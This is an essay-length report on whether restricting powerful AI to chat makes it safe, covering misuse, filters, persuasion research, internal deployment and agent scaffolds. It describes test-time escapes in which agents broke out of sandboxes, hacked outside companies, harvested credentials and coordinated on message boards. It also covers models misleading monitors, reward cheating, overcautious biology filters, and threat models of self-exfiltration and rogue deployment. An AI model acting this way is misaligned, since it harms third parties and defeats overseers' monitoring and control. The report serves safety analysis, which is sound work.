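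If this is right, catastrophe could come sooner than Carlsmith's scenario suggests, because it requires only very capable AI. Making an AI do what its user wants would not prevent such a catastrophe, since that is what this user needs. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, is a small precedent. It was a sophisticated weapon with no goals, and people provided the intelligence and strategy.

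One objection is that this is the ordinary problem of dual-use technology, which people can use for good or ill. Nuclear physics has the same problem, and governments deal with it through policing, export controls and treaties. Defenders of the argument reply that AI is unusually broad, since one system could help with weapons, hacking and propaganda at once. Copying the system also costs almost nothing, whereas each new bomb needs more scarce material.

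The reply gives good reasons to expect access to AI to be hard to control. But the objection is right that human plotters have weaknesses that software lacks. They have to buy equipment, recruit helpers and communicate, and the police have long experience of catching plotters through these activities. How much a chat-only rule helps also depends on how many helpers a plot needs. A would-be dictator relies on soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse or talk. AI agents could replace many of them, while a chatbot can only advise the dictator on how to manage them. A small group trying to release a pathogen needs few accomplices but a lot of instruction, which a chat-only rule does little to stop them getting.

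### Refusals and filters

Developers therefore try to block the dangerous answers. They train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters, which are separate programs that screen conversations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a model on general release whose filters send questions on certain sensitive topics to a less capable model. Anthropic set the filters cautiously, knowing they would catch some harmless requests. The filters triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

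That caution also blocked legitimate questions from biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Much of the knowledge that helps an attacker also helps a doctor, and a filter screens questions without information about who is asking or why.

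Filters are getting harder to beat. For some kinds of malicious request, AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get around the safeguards of two models released six months apart, though it found weaknesses in every system it tested. Open-weight models are a bigger weakness, because their parameters are published for download and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's filters. On hacking tasks, AISI found that two leading open models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, filtering a closed model's answers about hacking gives defenders a few months' head start.

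Refusals and filters act on what the user asks for, so they offer much less protection when the request is innocent but the answer is harmful.

### Changing people's minds

An AI that could persuade anyone of anything would have little need to act directly, because it could get people to act for it. There is now extensive evidence on ordinary political persuasion, and the most striking finding is how much the results depend on whether people take part in the discussion at all.

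*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructing it in how to argue made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. These are relative gains, so a 51 per cent improvement would take a model that had moved opinion by 8 percentage points to about 12. Making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual mattered less.

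The more persuasive methods worked by getting the models to produce a lot of relevant information quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that these methods also made the models less accurate. Users may therefore find a less truthful chatbot more convincing. But outsiders can look for false claims, because they can check facts without knowing anything about the model's goals.

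*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that experiments on AI persuasion have shifted attitudes by 10 percentage points or more, and it also found sizeable effects on political behaviour. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) draws on studies with over 80,000 participants and concludes that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

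But researchers usually pay people to discuss a topic they might never have raised. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to normal use. They built their own chatbot service and gave 3,160 registered voters in three American states four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

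Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). A single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

The stealthy chatbot mostly lacked opportunities to persuade. Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, but basic income came up in an average of only three conversations over the whole period for users whose chatbot argued for it, and in fewer than two for users whose chatbot argued against it. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, and that share rose to 60 per cent. A company that wanted to influence its users could use the same methods more aggressively, though it would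 also be more likely to get caught.

Velez and colleagues measured the 21-point shift straight after the conversation, so it doesn't show how long such effects last. In a side experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. The effect on participants' opinions fell from 0.17 standard deviations at first to 0.10 three weeks later, so about 60 per cent of it remained.

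None of this is close to control over people. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, and people give up nothing by changing a survey answer. Taking control of a society would mean getting many people to act against their own interests for a long time, while others argued back. A one-point shift across a whole electorate, if a single company's chatbot produced it, could still decide a close election, which is a serious danger to democracy. It would give power to whoever ran the chatbot, and voters could later take that power away unless the winner stopped them.

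Averages are less reassuring if an AI needs only one accomplice. If one user in 10,000 would do almost anything a trusted chatbot suggested, a service with 100 million users would have 10,000 such people. These figures are invented, but survey experiments can't rule them out, because they measure typical people rather than the most suggestible. A chat-only role does make such people harder to find, because the model has to wait for them to start a conversation and normally can't carry messages between users. AISI describes a model without that restriction which, during a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, tried without authorisation to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

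The best-known evidence about a single determined target is much weaker. It comes from a footnote to *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book by Singularity Institute co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Yudkowsky recalls playing a confined AI in a private chat with another person, who played the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper stood to lose $20 by letting him out, and Yudkowsky staked nothing. He says he got the gatekeeper to let him out without a trick such as offering more money.

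This shows that someone who expected to hold firm gave in, but it is little evidence of anything else. The chat was private, so nobody else can tell which arguments worked or whether they would work on a trained guard. The gatekeeper was risking only $20 in a game, and both players were human. A superhuman persuader might do far better than Yudkowsky, but role-play can't show how much better, or whether precautions such as requiring several people to agree would stop it.

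### Alice and the plan she does not understand

Yudkowsky and Soares say their main argument doesn't depend on manipulation. Suppose an AI is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice, and its developers hope it will produce miraculous new technology through her. She will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, because the aim is to build something no human could build unaided. Alice then becomes the AI's arms and legs, they write. Even if she is loyal, intelligent and suspicious, she can still assemble something whose purpose she never discovers.

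An AI whose computers were buried in concrete would be "safe, but useless". On this view, whatever lets an AI do great good also lets it do great harm.

*What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, from If Anyone Builds It, responds to a suggestion Yudkowsky and Soares had heard from people in the industry, that a powerful AI could save the world just by talking, for instance by persuading politicians to ban dangerous AI development. If honest arguments are enough, they reply, people can make those arguments now. If the job needs superhuman persuasion, the AI must be able to predict in detail how people will react and steer them towards an unlikely outcome. They doubt that such an ability would stay limited to the assigned task. An AI trained to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, and an AI that understands people well enough to persuade world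 leaders should be able to see that its own goals, whatever they are, would be easier to reach outside its operators' control.

The dilemma is persuasive about an AI's ability but less so about its danger, because a dangerous AI also needs harmful goals and a way to act on them. How much safety developers lose by letting an AI affect the world depends on what people can find out about its answers before acting on them, which varies greatly. Yudkowsky and Soares instead treat safety as lost as soon as the AI can affect the world.

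A machine-checked proof, such as the one Anthropic's models produced for Fermat's Last Theorem, is about as easy to verify as any work an AI could produce. Finding each step may take great ingenuity, but a simple program can confirm that it follows from the ones before, so even a hostile AI could not slip in a false step. Alice doesn't need to understand the proof or trust its author. People still have to check that the formal statement at the top expresses the theorem they intended, but that is far easier than following the whole proof. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that computers can check proofs, but they doubt that any proof would by itself protect the world from a dangerous AI.

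The electronic devices that the same models designed are harder to verify. Anthropic says that they work, but someone had to build them to find that out. Testing whether a device does its job doesn't show whether it also does something else. An engineer could probably rule that out in a simple circuit by inspecting it, but might learn very little from inspecting a machine built on principles that no engineer knows.

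Drugs are harder still. Suppose a side effect strikes a proportion $p$ of patients and a trial has $n$ patients. The chance of seeing at least one case is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A trial with 3,000 patients has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000, but only a 26 per cent chance for one that strikes one in 10,000. Regulators accept this because side effects aren't designed to escape detection. Testing is good at catching accidental harms, but much less good at catching harms hidden by someone who knows what the tests are. A designer who wanted to hide a harm could make it appear ten years after treatment, and no two-year trial would find it, however many patients it had.

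The Alice argument is strong for inventions that people can neither inspect nor test thoroughly, but weak for answers they can check. Plenty of valuable work is checkable or close to it, such as finding a bug that a programmer can then reproduce. Alice can also insist on designs simple enough for her to follow, but she would have to give up some of the miracles, which Yudkowsky and Soares would say are the reason anyone builds such an AI.

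Some people are already in a mild version of Alice's position. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had five biologists with PhDs work with people skilled in using language models to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating said the task would have been impossible without the model. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, but the specialists noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model hadn't mentioned. In its weapons-related tests, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial likewise took bad advice about materials into the laboratory. As far as anyone can tell, these errors weren't deliberate, but people who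 can't spot them are unlikely to spot deliberate ones.

### Delay, and the option of saying no

When people carry out an AI's plan by hand, others have time to question it, even if nobody can check it fully. The people doing the work have to order parts, hire staff and put up a building, and a supplier or inspector may ask what it is for. At one step a day, a plan with 1,000 steps would take them nearly three years, while an AI agent with control of machines and money might do much of it in an afternoon.

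The extra years are a large advantage against a plot that people would recognise as one. Time helps the police stop a terrorist cell, and it would help a government that saw an AI's users gathering weapons. But Alice and her colleagues believe they are building something wonderful, so in their case the extra years help only if somebody has a reason to look for the flaw and some chance of finding it.

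People can also ignore a chatbot, as they often ignore doctors and financial advisers, and this is a real safeguard against strange or alarming advice. The safeguard is weaker when the chatbot has already been right several hundred times, and weaker still when the user can't do the job without it. The seven participants who called the crop task impossible without the model could not have rejected all of its advice without abandoning the task. A single laboratory could also build a dangerous design that all the others had rejected.

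A chat-only role is most useful against harm that requires acting quickly or without human help. It keeps the AI from moving money, breaking into computers or seeking out accomplices on its own, and it leaves an aspiring dictator dependent on human staff. It gives much less protection against a few malicious people who mainly lack knowledge. The quality of the filters and the spread of open weights matter more in that case. A chat-only role also does little to protect people from a harmful AI-generated design that passes every test they know how to run. That danger is small while models still make mistakes that specialists catch, but it will grow if people keep asking AI for things that no specialist can judge.

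## Is a powerful model safe while it stays inside the company that built it?

If nobody outside a company can use its most capable model, the model can't coach a terrorist or give Alice a design she doesn't understand. But the company's own staff usually still use it, often as an agent with broad access to company systems, while the public has an older model or none.

Internal deployment means using a model for real work inside the company that built it. The model writes and tests software, runs experiments and helps to train its successors. At Anthropic, models also check records of other models' behaviour for signs of trouble and look for weak points in the company's sandboxes, the isolated computing environments where other models are trained and tested. This work has real effects, so by Carlsmith's definition the model is deployed before any customer uses it.

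By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by early April, the company's use of autonomous agents had outgrown its traditional methods of controlling access and monitoring. Companies use models internally for varying lengths of time before releasing them. Anthropic was training Mythos Preview in February 2026 and put a model of the same class on general release in June. Other models are never released. In May and June, OpenAI began training several research models that it didn't intend to release, including one comparable in scale to its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol.

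Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that a misaligned model is more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through outside use. Another of Anthropic's risk reports lists ways this could happen. A model could plant hidden flaws in code to help later misaligned models, poison those models' training data, copy itself to computers outside the company, or run unauthorised copies of itself on the company's machines. A model working as a customer's agent would have few chances to do any of these.

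### Escapes during testing

Carlsmith calls it "unintentional deployment" when a system gains real-world influence during training or testing, without anyone deciding to deploy it. This was hypothetical when he wrote in 2021, but in the summer of 2026 several developers disclosed that it had happened to them.

In the largest case, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models in July, including a research model it did not plan to release, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Each agent was supposed to work alone, without the internet. Instead, agents used an internal server as a message board, found ways onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. METR counted about 700 agents taking part in the attack over six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700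 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring.

Impossible tasks seem to have been a large part of the cause of the incident. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before then. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Earlier training had also rewarded some agents for cheating. Many of the agents already had the right answer but kept going because they had misjudged how OpenAI would mark it, so the attack did not raise their scores.

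OpenAI also found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is a small, real example of instrumental convergence, and evidence that the idea is not purely theoretical. It still falls far short of the Catastrophic Goal Pursuit that Thorstad doubts, because the agents were trying to pass a test, they got in each other's way, and some refused to take part.

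Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure and eventually found four incidents. All of them happened in exercises that an outside company, Irregular, had built. In each exercise, a model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic was running the models without the filters it puts on released ones because it wanted to measure their full ability.

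| Model | Harm outside the exercise | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials and several hundred rows of a company's data, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems ran, then entered a security company's database | Explained the signs away and carried on |
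| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Eventually stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* blamed the set-up more than the models. The company thought the models had attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of the exercise. By September, it had partly changed its mind. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic describes restarting the Mythos 5 run from various points with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown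 the same outputs without the preceding history, were much more likely to conclude that the outputs came from real systems.

Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning had been biased towards carrying on. The research model continued the attack in most of the reruns, although its decision to stop had looked encouraging in July. The company found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide their actions.

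Meta and Google made similar disclosures. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports one victim, and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports three.

The damage in all these cases was far below the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and no known case involved a model seeking lasting power for itself. But they show that a developer can lose control of where a model acts without choosing to release it. Carlsmith allowed only a percentage point or two for everything outside his six premises, including this kind of failure. That now looks rather low, since four leading developers disclosed such failures within a few months.

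The same model may even be safer as a public product than in the laboratory. OpenAI later measured how often a model would attack infrastructure during the same hacking test, and found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filters on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Developers can't simply leave such protections on, because they need to know what a model can do without them, so the sandbox and the monitoring become much more important.

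AI agents doing ordinary work inside a company might also start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined this risk with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made it highly robust against efforts to shut it down. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

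### How closely do companies watch?

Even so, a company has much more control over a model it hasn't released. It can stop the model without cutting off millions of customers, and it doesn't have to recall copies from other people's computers. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on the day its review found suspicious records. OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, it was still holding back its largest planned training run.

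A developer can also undo training. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit it had picked up from flawed training exercises. The company went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the exercises.

The incidents are weaker evidence of close supervision. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm led to an investigation. A team at OpenAI had seen agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp what this meant. Anthropic's earliest incident took place in January and came to light in August. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. In another case, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange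 messages. The company seems to have known about this for months before the public did, according to Moody (2026) in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*.

OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But a model can mislead the monitor watching it. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described everything as a simulation. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, catch the incidents reliably, but the company built them after it had seen those incidents.

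A model with few users can still get heavy use. Anthropic's wider search covered roughly 481 million transcripts. Its first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500.

If each run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one harmful run would be 35 per cent in 10,000 runs and 99 per cent in 100,000. These figures only illustrate how even very rare failures become likely over many runs, because the real risk depends heavily on the set-up and four of the six runs came from the same faulty exercise.

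### Stolen weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the parameters that training produces, can run the model without filters, as with an open-weight model. They can also train away its refusals and connect it to any tools. The developer can't recover the stolen copy and may not know about the theft. Withholding a model also gives rivals and foreign governments more reason to steal it, since they can't pay to use it.

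Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These measures are substantial, but outsiders have little basis for judging whether they would stop a determined state.

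Attackers also target organisations that test unreleased models. METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but treated both incidents as near-misses. Neither incident directly threatened a developer's weights, but they show that outside scrutiny carries a risk, because every organisation with special access gives attackers another target.

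A model could also carry out the theft. Anthropic now prepares for its own models hacking their way out of its systems, as well as for outsiders breaking in. In July, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster that ran virtual machines. Copying a large model out would presumably have taken several more steps, but few human thieves would start with that much access.

### AI that speeds up AI research

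Even if a company's sandboxes are perfectly secure and nobody steals anything from it, its models can still help it build better ones, which then help build the next generation. Baum called this intelligence amplification, and keeping the models from the public doesn't prevent it.

Counting the code that AI writes gives only a rough idea of how much it helps. If researchers spend a share $c$ of their time on coding, and AI makes that part $k$ times as fast, their work as a whole speeds up by

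$$S=\frac{1}{(1-c)+c/k}$$

If researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes that coding eight times faster, their work overall speeds up about 1.8 times. Even instant coding would only double their original speed, unless AI also helped them choose experiments and interpret results. How much extra code speeds up research is still in dispute. Kwa, who has modelled this, notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

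Anthropic said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Webull, a financial news feed. The company was less confident of this than before, because its models were starting to reach the maximum score on its most concrete tests. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had found the conclusion of the company's February report inadequately supported, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

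METR then spent months studying the company from the inside. According to the summary of its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speedup.

This can be consistent with Anthropic's August statement, because one compares the current pace of progress with the earlier pace and the other compares it with what the pace would be without AI. If the earlier pace was 1, the current pace is 2, and AI is responsible for 60 per cent of the increase, then the pace without AI would be 1.4. Progress is twice as fast as before, but AI is speeding it up by a factor of only $2/1.4$, or about 1.4.

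Anthropic's formal threshold requires that progress be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI be a plausible cause. The company has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She works at METR but had no part in the study. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But it is far from certain that the acceleration will compound. A doubling over one period doesn't show that the next doubling will come faster, and the lower end of METR's range is a much more modest gain.

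Outsiders can check little of this. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same sort of access to internal systems as its employees have. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. Worrying about a race is sensible, but the redactions leave the public relying on the judgement of a few people. Testing from outside is also getting less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

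### How much time does withholding a model buy?

Withholding a model keeps it away from malicious customers and gives its developer time to fix problems. That time is probably a matter of months, and the developer could lose it entirely if the model is stolen. On AISI's hacking tasks, open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, and OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open ones, will soon match what its agents did in July.

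Those months can be useful. In simulated coding tasks, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 tried to escape its sandbox in 59 per cent of runs, while the later Opus 5 did so in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. In a closer imitation of the Mythos 5 incident, the two newer models took seriously harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, down from about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real one.

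The company's private lead can grow while it withholds a model. If its research runs at $r$ times the old pace for the $t$ months before release, it makes as much progress as it used to make in $r \times t$ months. At double speed, for example, six months of research would produce a year's worth of progress. Regulators and rival researchers would then be studying a model well behind the company's latest work.

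A developer could avoid this by leaving the withheld model unused, or by pausing the training of its successors, as OpenAI partly did after July. Either way, it would lose the work the model could have done, while its competitors kept using their models.

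## How hard is it to turn a chatbot into an agent?

A company that releases a model for conversation only is relying on nobody connecting the model's text to software that acts on it. Making that connection takes very little work. Most scaffolds are some version of this loop:

```
conversation = goal + list of permitted actions
repeat:
    text = model(conversation)
    add text to conversation
    if text says the task is finished: stop
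    action = the command marked in text
    result = run(action)
    add result to conversation
```

Only the `run` line affects anything outside the conversation. The whole loop is very nearly the "master" program that Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011.

Suppose the goal is to find the longest recipe in a folder and save its name in a new file, using only commands typed into a terminal.

1. The model writes a command to count the words in every file whose name ends in ".txt". The scaffold runs it and adds the result to the conversation. The result is an error message, because the folder has no such files.
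2. With the error now in front of it, the model writes a command to count the words in every file, whatever its name. The result lists bread at 412 words, curry at 655 and soup at 230.
3. The model writes a command that saves the word "curry" in a new file. The scaffold runs it and reports that it worked.

The model then writes that the task is finished, and the scaffold stops.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex sends the model the whole conversation on every cycle, so the cost adds up. If each cycle adds $k$ words, $n$ cycles send

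$$k\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

words in total. At 300 words a cycle, 100 cycles come to about 1.5 million words, though Codex saves money by reusing earlier computation. When the conversation gets too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, so an agent on a long job is partly working from a summary of what it has already done.

The list of permitted actions may restrict an agent less than it appears to. A single entry, "run terminal commands", allows most of what a person could do at the same keyboard. Codex runs its own terminal commands in a sandbox, but Bolin notes that the sandbox doesn't cover tools users add from elsewhere, which have to enforce their own limits.

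### How little code it takes

A tutorial by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, gives a complete agent in about 60 lines of code. The agent searches the model's reply for a marked block of text and runs whatever is inside. The same team maintains mini-SWE-agent, a slightly larger program for fixing software bugs. The project's page, *Nano SWE Agent*, puts its core at about 100 lines. The program's only tool is the terminal, and it works with "literally any model" because it can find commands in plain text.

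The loop is old by the standards of the field. In 2023 an open-source program called Auto-GPT ran GPT-4 in such a loop and became briefly famous, but it often repeated the same steps without making progress. In 2024 mini-SWE-agent's developers put a lot of effort into special tools and interfaces to help models. A year later, they found that better models no longer needed most of these.

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports how 88 combinations of model and scaffold scored on fixing 500 real software bugs. Nearly all the combinations used the scaffold mini-SWE-agent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fixed 97.0 per cent of the bugs, while Command A, the weakest model, fixed 7.8 per cent with the same scaffold. More elaborate scaffolds didn't help. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6 per cent with mini-SWE-agent and 85.8 per cent with Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 per cent with mini-SWE-agent and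 76.4 per cent with Codex. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because the top scores are close to the maximum.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear advantage for the commercial scaffolds either. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with a very simple loop in 50.7 per cent of the samples.

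Still, a good scaffold can matter a lot for some kinds of work. Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026) reports that, on a test of reproducing scientific results from code, three generations of Claude scored 18 to 36 percentage points higher with Claude Code than with a standard research scaffold. But this is not much of an obstacle to someone who wants to build an agent, because good scaffolds are easy to get. Codex's scaffold is open source, and Bolin explains that users can point it at any model service that follows the same technical format.

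### Staying on course

The loop lets a model act, but it doesn't make the model good at long tasks. METR measures this ability with a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, a conference organiser, Becker of METR put the horizon at about 4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus and 15 minutes for OpenAI's o1-preview. In its reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, an essay criticising its methods, METR said the horizon of the later Claude Opus 4.6 was too long for its tasks to measure accurately.

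Succeeding half the time is a low standard for unsupervised work. If a project consisted of five tasks of that length, and failures were independent and nobody fixed them, the agent would finish it about 3 per cent of the time.

Current models still do worse as tasks get longer. DeepSWE is a set of 113 long programming tasks, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says all the entries on its public leaderboard use mini-SWE-agent. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists GPT-6 Astra at 74.1 per cent and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 68.5 per cent. Kimi K3 had scored 93.4 per cent on the shorter SWE-bench tasks. Length may not explain the whole drop, because DeepSWE's tasks are new, while SWE-bench uses old bugs from public projects, and models may have seen the fixes in training.

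METR's transcripts show some ways agents go wrong. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. In another task, it could query a function only a limited number of times, and it wasted most of those queries on an automated script that didn't print the answers.

Developers now use reinforcement learning in simulated work environments to improve models' performance. For programming, an environment might contain a copy of a software project with a known bug and tests that only a correct fix will pass. The model attempts the fix many times in a loop like the one above, and training makes the choices in its successful attempts more likely, so nobody has to demonstrate the right steps. Because the reward depends on the result of the whole attempt rather than on how good each reply looks, the model can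 learn to check its work, recover from errors and keep going.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven and more like agents. This is surely right about persistence, which is much of what such training rewards. It is less clear that a model that persists at its tasks also acquires goals that outlast them. In the incidents of summer 2026, models persisted recklessly, but Anthropic found no sign that its own models had any aim beyond the exercise.

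### A model trained to act, behind a chat window

Two chatbots can look identical even though their developers trained them very differently. The first ChatGPT was trained for conversation, and anyone who put it in a loop got an unreliable agent. But a company could also offer a model trained for months in simulated offices as a chatbot without tools. That model would already have an agent's skills, so a customer would only have to supply the loop.

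Training a model to use tools can leave visible traces. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. Even when given no tools, the model wrote requests to use particular ones, consistently enough for Mavrin to work out which tools it had used in training. In an ordinary chat window, nothing would have carried out those requests.

Mavrin then built a scaffold that supplied those tools and used the model's own message format. With it, the model scored 60.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, close to OpenAI's published 60.7 per cent, which nobody had independently reproduced before. Vals AI got 33.6 per cent from the larger gpt-oss-120b with mini-SWE-agent. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that a model can look much less capable in an unfamiliar loop than in the one it trained on. Someone who tests a chatbot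 in a makeshift loop could therefore badly underestimate how well it would work as an agent.

A model can also keep its conversational habits when it runs as an agent. METR noticed that GPT-5, running in Codex with no human present, often ended its work with a short report and an offer such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git."

A developer can keep a model a chatbot by leaving out either the tools or the training for long tasks. Leaving out the tools is inexpensive but easy to reverse. Leaving out the training is a much stronger limit, because a customer can't replace it with an afternoon's programming, but the developer would also lose most of the market for agents.

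### Who can enforce a chat-only limit?

A company that runs a model on its own computers can offer a chat window with no tools, monitor conversations, limit how many messages a customer sends and close accounts. But it can't control what happens to the model's replies after the customer receives them.

Many companies sell programmers direct access to a model, so that the programmers' software can send it messages. Such a company could switch off the official feature for using tools, but that wouldn't prevent anyone from building an agent. For example, the first version of mini-SWE-agent, a program built to run the SWE-bench test, found its commands in the model's ordinary text, according to SWE-bench. Someone who has only a chat window can copy commands across by hand, or write software that does the copying. The company could block every reply that contains a command, but that would also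 block replies to programmers who just want to know which command to type.

Looking for signs of a loop makes more sense. An account that replies within a second, sends only the output of programs and carries on all night is probably automated. Monitoring for these signs could catch a lot of casual agent-building. But a careful customer could slow the loop down and disguise the messages, so the company can police a chat-only limit on a hosted model but can't stop all evasion.

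Developers can't police how people use a model with open weights, because users run it on their own or rented computers, where the developer can't see what they do and has no accounts to close. Unless governments restrict the publication of weights, a chat-only limit on a closed model is effective only until an open model matches that model's capabilities.

Open models seem to lag behind closed ones by four to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its combined index of abilities, and the lag in hacking at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably closer to the truth, since developers can't tune their models to tests they haven't seen. The lag might grow if closed models were harder to use, because open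 developers can train their models on closed models' answers.

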